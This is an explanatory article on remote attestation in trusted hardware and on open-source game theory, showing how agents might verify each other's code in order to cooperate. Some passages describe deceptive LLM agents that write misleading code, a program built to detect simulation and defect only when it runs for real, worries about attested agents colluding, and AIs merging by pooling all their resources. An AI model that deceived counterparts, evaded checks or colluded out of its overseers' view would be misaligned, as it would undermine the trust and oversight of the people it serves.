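# Remote attestation and trusted hardware for verifying another agent's code

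## How a machine proves what it is running

Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party signed evidence of which program it has loaded. The evidence comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that also isolates the program from the machine's owner. Chip makers sell the technology mainly to companies that want to rent servers without letting the servers' owners read their data.

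The same procedure can work for two software agents whose owners have never met. Suppose a bakery chain runs a purchasing agent, A, and a flour mill runs a sales agent, B. The bakery would let A reveal the bakery's highest price if B computes a fair price from both sides' figures and then deletes them. The mill can promise that B does this and even send the source code, but the bakery cannot tell whether B is running that code. The mill has the same problem with A.

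In each case, the main threat is the operator, meaning whoever controls the machine on which an agent runs, including its system software and physical access to it. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) lists what a hostile operator may do under Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a technology that protects whole virtual machines. The operator may take over the boot firmware, the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine). It may also interrupt the protected program at any point, try to read or overwrite its memory, and feed it false inputs, including the time of day. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), a talk on AMD's counterpart to TDX, adds that the operator may start the customer's program from an altered copy.

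Neither technology stops the operator from shutting the machine down, so the mill can always make B stop responding when it suits the mill. Intel's threat model also excludes attacks that inject hardware faults or infer secrets from timing or power consumption. Intel's technology does not defend against someone who physically restores old memory contents.

### From launch to quote

Attestation needs three tools from cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same number. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A certificate chain is a series of signed statements in which each key is used to certify the next, starting with a key the checker already accepts. That first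 key, or the company behind it, is called the root of trust.

The procedure begins at launch. A program whose memory lies inside a TEE is an enclave, and a confidential virtual machine is an enclave that holds a whole operating system. As the hypervisor copies the first pages of memory into the enclave, the chip maker's hardware or firmware hashes them into a running total. Powell gives AMD's rule in slightly simplified form, where D is the total and H the hash function:

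D ← H(D ‖ page ‖ metadata)

The final value of D is the measurement. The untrusted hypervisor does the loading, but this gives it no advantage. Although the operator can load any program, it cannot load one program and obtain the measurement of another.

In TDX this launch measurement covers only the virtual firmware, the first code to run. Four other registers record what loads later, such as the operating system's kernel and the applications. Software inside the enclave updates a register R with a new value v by the rule R ← SHA-384(R ‖ v), where SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Recorded values cannot be removed, so a malicious program that starts late cannot erase the record of its own loading. This works only if every stage records the next one before starting it. If the kernel starts a program without recording it, the registers will not reveal the omission.

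Next the verifier, the party checking the enclave, sends a challenge: a random number it has never used before. Without this challenge, the operator could run the honest program once, save the evidence, swap in a different program and replay the evidence indefinitely. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues explain in *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for attestation, that a challenge establishes only that the signing happened after the verifier chose the number. The measurements may be much older, and the machine's state may change a moment after the signing.

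The enclave now passes the challenge to the processor, which in TDX accepts 64 bytes of the enclave's choosing. Cheng and colleagues describe what follows. The processor returns a report containing the measurements, the version numbers of its security firmware and those 64 bytes, under an authentication code whose key never leaves the chip. Only software on the same chip can check that code, which makes the report useless to a stranger. So a special enclave written by Intel, the quoting enclave, checks the report and replaces the code with an ordinary digital signature. The result is a quote:

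quote = (m, t, d, σ), where σ = Sign(ak, m ‖ t ‖ d)

Here m stands for the measurements, t for the firmware versions, d for the enclave's 64 bytes, and ak for the attestation key, the secret key that signs quotes.

The verifier can accept a signature by ak because a second Intel enclave has certified ak with a key derived from the platform's hardware secrets. Intel has issued a certificate for that key after checking the processor's registration. The verifier follows the signatures from the quote up to Intel. It also checks that Intel has revoked none of the keys, that the firmware is up to date, and that its own challenge appears in d.

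Then it compares m with the value it expected, which is most of the verifier's own work. Intel's infrastructure confirms that a quote came from a genuine Intel platform, but customers have to judge the contents for themselves (*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, 2026). Since a valid quote can describe a malicious program, the bakery needs to know in advance what the measurement of an honest B would be. It usually finds this by building the published source code itself and hashing the result, which helps only if the build produces the same bytes every time.

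The mill could still cheat by relaying the challenge. Suppose it runs a dishonest agent but also keeps an honest enclave on another server. The dishonest agent forwards the bakery's challenge to the enclave, collects a genuine quote and passes it back. The quote passes every check, so the bakery sends its confidential data to the wrong program.

The remedy is to tie the quote to a key. After launch, the enclave generates a new key pair, keeps the private key in its protected memory and puts a hash of the public key into d. The bakery encrypts what it sends next with the public key. A dishonest relay can still pass the quote along, but it cannot read what follows. The challenge and the key can share d because a single hash of both fits into its 64 bytes. AMD's version has a field of the same size for the same purpose.

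### Two agents attest to each other

In attestation between two agents, each verifies the other. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-message protocol for this, designed for Arm processors. The steps below adapt it to agents A and B, with a standard key exchange in which a and b are secret numbers and gᵃ and gᵇ are their public counterparts.

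1. A's enclave picks a secret a and a challenge n₁. It sends gᵃ and n₁ to B.
2. B's enclave picks a secret b and a challenge n₂. It obtains a quote whose d is the hash of n₁, gᵃ and gᵇ, and sends gᵇ, n₂ and the quote to A.
3. A checks the quote: certificate chain, revocations, firmware versions, measurement and d. If anything fails, A stops, having disclosed only a public key and a random number.
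4. A obtains a quote of its own, whose d is the hash of n₂, gᵇ and gᵃ, and sends it to B.
5. B makes the same checks on A's quote.
6. Each enclave combines its own secret with the other's public value. Both arrive at the same number, gᵃᵇ, and use it to encrypt everything that follows.

The bakery's price limit travels only after step 6. Neither operator can read it on the way.

The exchange is slightly asymmetrical because B has to show its quote to a party that has not yet proved anything. Birkholz and colleagues note that mutual attestation generally needs one side whose evidence is safe to show to a stranger. This is a minor concern for a published program. But if B's bargaining strategy is a trade secret, even a measurement reveals something, since anyone with a candidate copy of the code can hash it and compare. Their architecture also allows an arrangement modelled on passports, in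 which each agent shows its quote once to an outside checking service and afterwards presents only the service's signed verdict. The mill can then keep its measurement from the bakery, but both firms have to trust the service.

When all the checks have passed, A's side knows only that an enclave on some genuine processor is controlled by code with a known hash and is associated with a known public key. Guttman and Ramsdell reached this result in *Understanding Attestation* by applying an automated protocol analyser to Intel's older SGX technology. The checks don't establish that the code keeps the matching secret key to itself. For that, somebody must analyse the code and confirm that it generates the key pair, never leaks the secret key and uses it only as the protocol requires.

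In the worked example, a client sends an enclave a yes-or-no question and two random numbers, one to return for yes and one for no, all encrypted with the enclave's key. Given the premise about the code, the analysis showed that a returned number must have come from the enclave, but without that premise, an adversary could have sent it.

For small programs, people can now prove such premises by machine. In *Cerisier*, Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues (2026) consider a client that asks an untrusted party to run an enclave that computes the number 42. They prove that any result that passes the client's checks equals 42, whatever code the untrusted party runs. They also prove a result about mutual attestation. Both proofs cover enclaves on a single machine, so they don't cover the step in which a processor signs for a remote reader.

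### How the hardware families differ

Five products account for most discussion of attested agents. They differ in how much they wrap and in whose word the verifier finally takes.

| Family | What it isolates | What signs the quote | Root of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program's memory | Intel's quoting enclave | Intel |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Intel's quoting enclave | Intel |
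| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | AMD's firmware on a separate security processor | AMD |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from a customer's rented server | Amazon's hypervisor | Amazon |
| Nvidia confidential GPUs | The GPU's protected memory and its link to the processor | A security processor on the GPU | Nvidia |

SGX, which Intel introduced in 2015, has the smallest protected region. The operating system is outside it, so an analyst has little code to read. A confidential virtual machine includes a kernel and all its libraries in the protected region, which makes it easy to move an existing agent in but much harder to predict what the measured code will do.

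Signatures differ in whether they identify the machine. SGX originally used a group signature, which shows a verifier that a genuine Intel processor signed but not which one. Intel later added a scheme for servers that lets third parties do the verification. An AMD quote normally includes the identifier of a particular chip. AMD derives the signing key from a secret unique to that chip and the version numbers of its firmware, so the key changes if the reported firmware version changes. The owner of an AMD virtual machine can also supply a signed expected measurement before launch, and the firmware aborts the launch if the actual measurement differs.

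Amazon designs Nitro's isolation, runs the hypervisor, owns the data centre and signs the quote. With the Intel and AMD technologies, the company that signs is usually not the one that runs the data centre. If the mill rents from Amazon, a Nitro quote protects the bakery against the mill and its administrators, but not against Amazon.

Nvidia's GPUs matter because large AI models run on them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the GPU's protection depends on a TDX or SEV confidential virtual machine on the main processor, with encrypted traffic between the two. Anyone verifying an agent running on this hardware must therefore check two signed statements from different manufacturers. Nvidia burns an identity key into each GPU during manufacture and derives the attestation key from it. Outsiders know little more about the design, so Gu and colleagues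 had to piece it together from patents, talks and intercepted messages. The sources were inconsistent even about which component on the GPU performs the attestation.

The protection now slows well-configured systems only slightly when they answer queries. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on one eight-GPU server with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3% of their throughput when answering queries, while unadjusted software lost 30 to 40%. Training lost 10 to 13%. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, assumed the hardware was secure and did not time the attestation itself.

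### The idealised model

Theorists who want to prove something about attested programs need an object simpler than any of these products. Pass, Shi and Tramèr, in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, supplied the standard one. They imagine a single incorruptible party that stands in for every secure processor in the world and holds one pair of manufacturer's keys, the public mpk and the secret msk. Anyone who owns a processor can ask it for two things:

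- **install(prog)** sets up an enclave for the program prog with empty memory and returns a random identifier, eid.
- **resume(eid, inp)** runs the program on the input inp and the enclave's stored memory. It keeps the updated memory hidden and returns the output, outp, with the signature σ = Sign(msk, (idx, eid, prog, outp)), where idx labels the session.

Anyone can obtain the public key mpk and check the signature σ. In this model, attestation is therefore a publicly verifiable signature on the statement that a given program produced a given output. A real quote is slightly weaker because it covers only what the enclave loaded and 64 bytes that the enclave chooses. To extend the attestation to its output, the enclave can put a hash of the output in those bytes or sign the output with a key that the quote authenticates.

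Martinico and Kohlweiss, in *AGATE*, distinguish two guarantees in the model. Secrecy means that the operator learns nothing about the enclave's memory beyond the outputs, and correct execution means that a signed output came from the stated program. Correct execution can hold even when secrecy fails. Theorists have studied "transparent" enclaves, in which the operator sees all the randomness the program uses, and so every secret it creates, but the attestation key stays safe, so signed outputs are still authentic.

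If B's enclave is transparent, B cannot keep secrets from the mill. The mill can read the bakery's price limit and also b, which lets it compute the shared key and send messages in B's name. Correct execution is then guaranteed only for outputs that the hardware signs individually. B could still prove that it followed a published pricing rule.

The model also led to results its inventors did not expect. Pass and colleagues show that two parties who both own secure processors can compute any joint function of their private inputs, with security guarantees that hold no matter what other protocols run at the same time. The enclaves exchange keys, encrypt their owners' inputs to each other and each evaluate the function, much as in the exchange between A and B above. If only one party owns a processor, the same guarantees are impossible without additional trusted set-up.

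The manufacturer's key is the same everywhere, so a signature from one negotiation is valid evidence in any other setting. A party without a processor can therefore show the signature to outsiders as proof that someone who has one took part. When both parties own processors and the signatures are anonymous, either could have produced the signature alone, so it doesn't prove that the other took part.

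Fairness means that neither party can take the result and deny it to the other. For functions in general, this is impossible unless the processors have trusted clocks, but it is possible when both parties' processors have them. This matters to a bargaining agent because its counterpart's operator can cut the power.

Real hardware may not match the model closely. In *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves*, Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues (2017) gave machine-checked proofs that SGX and Sanctum, an academic design, implement an abstract enclave platform against adversaries with specified powers. Pass and colleagues explicitly do not claim that any existing processor realises their own model. Martinico and Kohlweiss doubt that one can, given the many published attacks. They point to a protocol that is secure in the ideal model but can leak its secrets if the operator can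 return an enclave to an earlier state.

People who agree on these mechanics still disagree about how useful a quote is to another agent. Some think attested code can provide a basis for cooperation between agents that would otherwise have no reason to rely on each other. Sceptics reply that it only moves the trust to manufacturers and data centres, or that knowing which program is running reveals little about its behaviour when that depends on a trained model. Others would replace the hardware with cryptographic proofs that a stated model produced a stated output. Some also fear that attestation will help agents collude.

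## The view that attested code lets agents cooperate

Supporters of attested agents hope that agents can make promises that don't depend on a court or a shared history. They draw on open-source game theory, which studies programs that read each other's source code before they act. The field's first results, which predate the hardware, assume that each program sees the other's true code. Supporters think an attestation quote can make this assumption hold between strangers.

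The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the bakery's agent A and the mill's agent B will deal only once. Each can enter its owner's true figures in the price calculation (cooperate, C) or falsify them (defect, D). The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

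If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore earns more by defecting in both cases, and so does B, so both defect and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Firms that dealt every week could punish a defection the following week, but a one-shot game gives them no chance to do so.

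In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz changed what the players choose. Instead of picking C or D, each owner submits a program, each program receives the other's source code as input, and the outputs are the moves. Write p(q) for the move that program p makes after reading program q. A pair (p\*, q\*) is a program equilibrium if, for every program p that the bakery could submit instead,

u(p\*(q\*), q\*(p\*)) ≥ u(p(q\*), q\*(p)),

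where u is A's payoff, and if the matching condition holds for B. This is Nash equilibrium with programs in place of moves. The difference lies in the last term, q\*(p). When the bakery swaps its program, B's program reads something new and may respond differently, so a defector can no longer count on the other side's cooperation.

Tennenholtz proved that many bargains become stable this way. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, restate the theorem that a program equilibrium can deliver any payoffs the players could reach with independent strategies, provided each player gets at least the amount the others could hold it to. In the game above that amount is 1, so mutual cooperation qualifies, but so do mutual defection and a deal in which B always cooperates and A cooperates two-thirds of the time. That deal gives A about 3.67 and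 B only 2.

The theorem therefore doesn't determine which bargain two agents will reach. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, expects conditional commitments to make new ways of cooperating possible. It also warns that they could make conflict worse if several parties lock in incompatible positions.

### Cooperating only with a copy

Tennenholtz's solution for the Prisoner's Dilemma is a program that game theorists call CliqueBot. It compares the opponent's source code with its own, character by character, cooperates if the two match and defects if they don't. If both owners submit CliqueBot, each earns 3. If the mill submits anything else, the other owner's CliqueBot defects, and the mill earns 1 at best. Neither owner gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

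CliqueBot only checks whether its opponent's code is identical to its own, so it doesn't need to understand what the code does. This makes it easy to build but fragile. Cooper and colleagues point out that if someone in another community writes a slightly different CliqueBot, the two versions will defect against each other. Even an extra comment in the code would cause this. The bakery and the mill would have to agree on one program in advance, down to the last character.

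### Cooperating on proof

In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a test of behaviour, in which a program cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate in return. They analysed idealised programs with unlimited computing power. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied a version that always halts. Their program, DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", checks every string of up to k characters for a valid proof that the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k). It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

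No opponent can exploit DUPOC as long as the proof system proves only true statements, because DUPOC then cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. An owner facing DUPOC can therefore earn at most 3, since earning 5 requires defecting against a cooperator.

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other once k is large enough. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Any such proof seems to need a proof about a proof about a proof, without end, in which case both searches would fail and both programs would defect. Critch and colleagues put the puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% of them wrongly predicted defection.

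A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 explains why the two copies cooperate. Write □P for "P has a proof". Löb showed that if a system proves □P → P, it also proves P. Now let P be the statement that the two copies cooperate. DUPOC's code implies □P → P, because if a short enough proof exists, both searches will find it and both programs will cooperate. P then follows by Löb's theorem. The argument for this case has four steps.

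1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, the copies cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking that proof is a mechanical task, so the system can also prove that Ψ has a proof. Put together, these two facts yield a proof that the copies cooperate.
3. The copies do cooperate if there is a proof that they will. So if Ψ has a proof, they cooperate. But this is just what Ψ means, so the steps so far amount to a proof of Ψ.
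4. Since Ψ has a proof, the copies cooperate.

Because Ψ refers to itself, the proof avoids the endless chain in which A proves that B proves that A proves, and so on. Critch had earlier proved a version of the theorem that tracks proof lengths, which guarantees that the proof fits within k characters when k is large.

Searching for a proof by going through strings in alphabetical order would take far too long. But the theorem doesn't depend on the search order, so the designers can put the right proof first in the list, and both programs then finish in a fraction of a second. DUPOC also cooperates with programs that have other designs or are written in other languages, provided they reliably cooperate with opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify. It will defect against a program that would cooperate but whose code is too tangled to analyse, which gives owners a reason to write agents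 that others can check. The programs can still cooperate when their choices are partly random. If two such programs each require cooperation with probability at least q and provide it with probability q, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1.

But what a program does by default, when it finds no proof, matters a great deal. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it seems friendlier than DUPOC, because by the same theorem each proves that the other will defect. They conclude that institutions about to disclose their inner workings should first change any policy of cooperating merely for lack of evidence against the other side.

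Even specialists misjudge these games. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, rebuilt the theory in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. They refuted one of the simplest examples from Critch and colleagues, about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent defects". Critch and colleagues had marked the example as easy and concluded that this program would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates, but it defects. An "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so the program makes the statement true by defecting. This means that if the statement can be proved, the program defects and the statement is true. Löb's theorem then guarantees that a proof exists.

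Duclaux and colleagues also determined the outcome of the match between DUPOC and its mirror image, which had been an open problem. The obvious argument is that swapping C and D everywhere turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves. The earlier work could not use this argument because its proof system did not treat the two letters alike. Duclaux and colleagues designed a proof system in which swapping the letters turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs therefore make opposite moves, and since no program can exploit DUPOC, it must be the one that defects, at every value of k. With the payoffs above, DUPOC earns 5 and its friendlier-looking mirror image earns 0.

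Some opponents cooperate only because a search of their own finds nothing. To recognise this cooperation, DUPOC needs a proof that the opponent's search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof can fit within the same length limit. The answer depends on an unsolved problem about how long a system's proofs of its own consistency must be. It therefore helps if an agent written for others to verify cooperates for a reason that can be proved directly.

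Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. The possible payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1. Every population that started from a random mixture ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection remained an equilibrium. DUPOC had a weight of at least one ninth in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and no other program appeared in all of them. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation. These results depend on the choice of programs, but they are some evidence that cooperation can spread as well as persist.

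### Cooperating after a simulation

Proving how an opponent will behave is hard when the opponent is a large neural network. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 design avoids the need for proofs by running the opponent's program. With a small probability ε, the agent cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and makes the same move as the simulated opponent.

Without the ε, two such programs would simulate each other forever. The ε gives each level of the simulation a chance of stopping, so the chain ends with probability 1, after (1 − ε)/ε nested runs on average (19 for ε = 0.05). The innermost program cooperates without running a simulation, and each program above it copies that move, so two copies always cooperate.

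The drawback is that defectors gain a little. At ε = 0.05, a program that always defects earns 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2. More generally, if the mill submits a program that cooperates with probability p, the other program cooperates with probability q = ε + (1 − ε)p, and the mill earns 1 − p + 4q − pq on average. Full cooperation (p = 1) earns 3, and no other p earns more for any ε up to one third, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

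The simulating program only has to run its opponent, not analyze its code, so it treats two programs that act alike the same way even if their code is different. Cooper and colleagues show that this design has a problem with more than two players. If each program simulates two others, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for small ε the simulations multiply without end. They solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. Simulating programs can then sustain practically every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, which they prove is impossible without shared randomness.

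### From shown code to running code

All three designs assume that the code each program reads is the code its opponent runs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent and makes whatever move the player likes, the stable outcomes in pure strategies are exactly those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. The mill and the bakery are in this position if they only email each other their source code. Either firm can send the text of CliqueBot and run a defector, so neither has any reason to cooperate.

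Tim Freeman and Wei Dai discussed this problem on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, several years before Intel introduced SGX. Freeman proposed a way for an agent A to prove to another agent B that it runs source code S. A and B together monitor the construction of a new agent, A′, and both see that it runs S. A then transfers all its resources to A′ and shuts down. B doesn't need to inspect the old A, because the old A no longer controls anything.

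Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, proposed a more radical use for supervised construction. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge, but merging brings a lasting problem, which is that managers pursue their own interests. Dai, a cryptographer, argued that AIs would not have this problem. They could build a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals and transfer everything they own to it. Each side would need to verify the new AI only once, during construction, which seemed to Dai much easier than establishing what code an existing AI is running. Dai thought that whole societies of AIs might merge this way until only one was left.

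In 2009 Dai named the common technique "secure joint construction" and conjectured that merging and reading each other's source code are equally powerful. Agents that can read each other's code would probably all adopt the same decision procedure, and several machines running the same procedure can be regarded as one distributed machine. Conversely, agents that can merge can program the joint machine with any agreement that reading each other's code would have supported.

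Readers of this proposal turned it into a small game. Each player submits a joint plan and a fallback strategy. If the plans match, a joint machine carries out the plan. If they don't, each player plays its own fallback. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both would submit the plan "both cooperate" with the fallback "defect", and a player who submitted a different plan would earn 1 instead of 3. The readers concluded that if players can randomise, this merging game and the source-reading game support the same outcomes, namely all those that give each player at least what it could secure alone.

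One reader worried that whichever agent gave up its resources first would invite betrayal. Dai proposed programming the joint machine to prevent this. If B fails to transfer its resources, the machine behaves just as A would have, so A loses nothing by transferring first. Dai also stressed that the technique only enforces agreements and doesn't help agents reach them. Distance was a harder problem, because Freeman's procedure has to happen where both sides can watch it.

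An enclave carries out much the same procedure without the meeting, because the chip maker's hardware replaces the observers. Like Dai's check, a quote establishes what someone built at the start, which is simpler than finding out what an old and much-altered agent has become. The bakery and the mill can also do something like merging. They can agree on one program, launch it in a single enclave, and send in their figures only after both have checked the same quote.

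The owners remain responsible for Freeman's last step, in which the old agent gives up its resources. In the games, a program's output is the move, but a real enclave can commit its owner only to things that the enclave alone controls. A promise by A's enclave to pay is worth little if the bakery has kept another copy of the payment key and can empty the account.

### What a quote supplies to each design

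CliqueBot needs the least information, because A does not have to receive B's source code. A's enclave compares the measurement in B's quote, which is a hash of B's program, with its own. If the two hashes match, the programs are the same. A program can't contain its own hash, because inserting the hash would change the program and so change the hash, but the enclave can read its own measurement from the processor's report.

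The two firms can run identical programs despite their different interests, because private instructions, such as the bakery's price limit, can enter after launch as data that the measurement does not cover. The shared program then has to restrict what those instructions can change, or the mill could instruct its copy to cheat. Requiring identical programs is also brittle on this hardware, as it is for CliqueBot. Updating a library changes the measurement, and so does moving from Intel's processors to AMD's, which compute it differently. Two different programs cannot solve this by each including the other's hash in a list of acceptable partners, because changing one program changes its hash, which forces a change in the other, and so on. Both could instead accept any program signed by an agreed reviewer, but they would then have to trust the reviewer.

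Nobody can prove how a program will behave from its hash alone, so for DUPOC the mill also has to supply B's source code. A's enclave, or an auditor whom the bakery trusts, must check the source against the measurement in B's quote, so that a proof about the source also applies to the running program. The mill can send the proof along with the code, and A then only has to check it, which is quick.

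B must also see A's real code. A proves that B cooperates when B reads A's code, but a hostile operator could show B different code. So B has to check A's quote too, and the proof must assume that the two agents exchange quotes. Machine-checked results by Rousseau and colleagues suggest that such proofs are feasible for small enclave programs. AI is also reducing the human work involved. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of Duclaux and colleagues' Lean code, which runs to about 159,000 lines and was developed in about two months.

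The simulating program needs a runnable copy of everything that shapes its opponent's behaviour. For an agent built around a trained model, this means the weights (the billions of numbers that determine the model's outputs) and the scaffold (the ordinary code that prompts the model and carries out its actions). The quote again confirms that these are the files B's enclave loaded. Simulating a large model would also take a lot of computation, at 19 nested runs for each decision.

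Cooper and colleagues rely on a simulated program being unable to tell that it is in a simulation, but enclaves can give it a way to tell. A program in an enclave can ask the processor for a quote, and a copy of B inside A's enclave cannot get one that shows B's measurement. A dishonest mill could therefore write B to cooperate when the request fails and defect when it succeeds. A's simulation would then predict cooperation, but the real B would defect. To prevent this, the firms could divide each agent in two. An outer program, which both sides have reviewed, would handle quotes and messages, while the part that chooses the move would receive only the opponent's code and some random numbers.

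Designs that rely on proof are the hardest to apply when the agent is a neural network. Cooper and colleagues think it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large network, and a separate objection to attestation is based on how hard weights are to interpret. Supporters can answer that the model can write a short program to play the game on its behalf, so the other side has to verify only that program.

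### Language models as authors and readers

Two groups tested this idea in 2025. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) address the problem that one neural network can't make practical use of another's weights. In their method, each agent's strategy is readable code. A language model reads the opponent's code, writes a response, and revises it using the score and tests that catch programming errors. They report success in several coordination games and in a grid world where agents gather food together. The players in these tasks have largely the same interests, so the experiments test coordination more than the temptation to cheat.

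Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, used the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given above, but in matches of ten rounds. They first tested how well language models understand strategic code by having them read 239 programs from a public library and predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% of the time when they had replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models were less accurate on programs that make random choices. Newer models have long since overtaken all those tested.

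An imperfect reader may be good enough. Suppose A cooperates whenever a language model judges B's code to be cooperative, and the model is right with probability x, whichever kind of code it reads. If the mill submits a program that always cooperates, it earns 3x on average. If it submits one that always defects, it earns 5 when the model is fooled and 1 when it isn't, or 5 − 4x on average. Cooperating earns more when x exceeds 5/7, about 71%, and o4-mini's score was well above that. But that score overstates how reliable the model would be here, because the library's programs were not written to fool a language model, and a mill with 5 to gain would look for code that the model misreads.

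In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents write the programs themselves, using the open-weight model Kimi K2. Some agents had instructions to earn as much as possible, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. Each agent played ten matches against the same opponent and could study the opponent's previous program before writing its next one. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to write feints, code designed mainly to mislead, with any frequency. But they did not earn substantially more than their opponents. The honest agents relied mostly on defensive measures and lost a moderate amount to the other two types.

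This is encouraging for supporters, but it only partly tests the one-shot theory. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when the agents had a history of play to use. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they moved towards simple rules that reciprocate the opponent's moves, which work without access to source code. The researchers also passed the programs between the players, so no agent could show one program and run another.

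In the simulated evolution that followed, a population of honest agents was stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, where players move around a grid and can take coins meant for each other, agents that simply maximised their own payoff displaced both the honest and the deceptive agents.

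## Bargaining, disclosure and auctions inside enclaves

Attested agents could also change what two firms are willing to show each other. Suppose the mill has invented a flour treatment that keeps bread soft for a week and wants to sell the method to the bakery. The bakery won't pay before seeing the method, but has no need to pay afterwards. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this disclosure problem in 1962. A patent would protect the mill but require it to publish the method, and a non-disclosure agreement helps only if the mill can discover a breach and prove it in court.

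The problem exists because people can't forget on request. The bakery's agent can be programmed to forget the method unless the bakery buys it, and an attestation quote could convince the mill that the agent will do so.

### Committing to forget

Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, bring this idea into game theory, which normally assumes that players remember everything they have seen and done. They imagine a pill, X, that erases chosen memories. They model a player's knowledge by grouping situations the player can't tell apart into information sets. Taking X merges some of these sets for the rest of the game but doesn't affect payoffs directly. The other players can see who takes X, which matters because a seller will speak more freely only to a buyer whose forgetting it can observe.

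To solve Arrow's problem, the bakery deposits the price with a third party before inspecting the method. If it likes the method, the bakery keeps it and the mill gets the money. If not, the bakery takes the pill, forgets the method and gets its money back. The bakery can't gain by pretending to dislike a good method, because it would lose the method. Schlegel and Sun show that this is an equilibrium with suitable payoffs. Their paper is a collection of such examples and has no general theorem about when forgetting helps.

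One example, which they credit to Wei Dai, has numbers. A shop offers a perishable good to the same customer on two days. The customer values it at v on both days, and the shop knows only that v is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A shop that remembers its customers charges 0.3 on the first day. On the second day it charges 0.6 to a customer who bought and 0.3 to one who didn't. The customer foresees this and buys on the first day only if v is at least 0.6. The shop earns on average

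0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45,

where 0.4 is the probability that v exceeds 0.6, and the second 0.3 in the sum is the probability that v lies between 0.3 and 0.6. A shop that provably forgets charges 0.5 on both days and sells twice to half its customers, which earns it 0.5.

The shop gains 0.05 by forgetting, but the customer's average benefit falls from 0.325 to 0.25, so together they are worse off. Forgetting can therefore get one side a better deal at the other's expense as well as make trade possible, and owners of attested agents will presumably use it for both.

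### An agreement that deletes what it covers

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) adds a price and an enclave to this scenario. In its model, the two agents meet as follows.

1. The bakery gives its agent a budget, and the mill gives its agent the method.
2. Inside the enclave, the mill's agent shows the method to the bakery's agent.
3. The agents bargain over a price, and each then accepts or exits.
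4. If both accept, the enclave releases the method to the bakery and the payment to the mill. If either exits, the enclave deletes the session.

Let ω be what the method is worth with the bakery's investment, say $1,000,000, and let α be the fraction of this that the mill could earn alone, say 40%. Without protection, the bakery would take whatever it saw, so the mill shows nothing and earns $400,000. Inside the enclave, a deal creates an extra $600,000, which the agents split equally. The price is

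P = ω(1 + α)/2 = $700,000,

and the bakery keeps $300,000. The main theorem concerns agents that serve their owners perfectly and an enclave secure enough for the value of the secret. Under those conditions, the only equilibrium is full disclosure at this price, and both sides do better than without the enclave.

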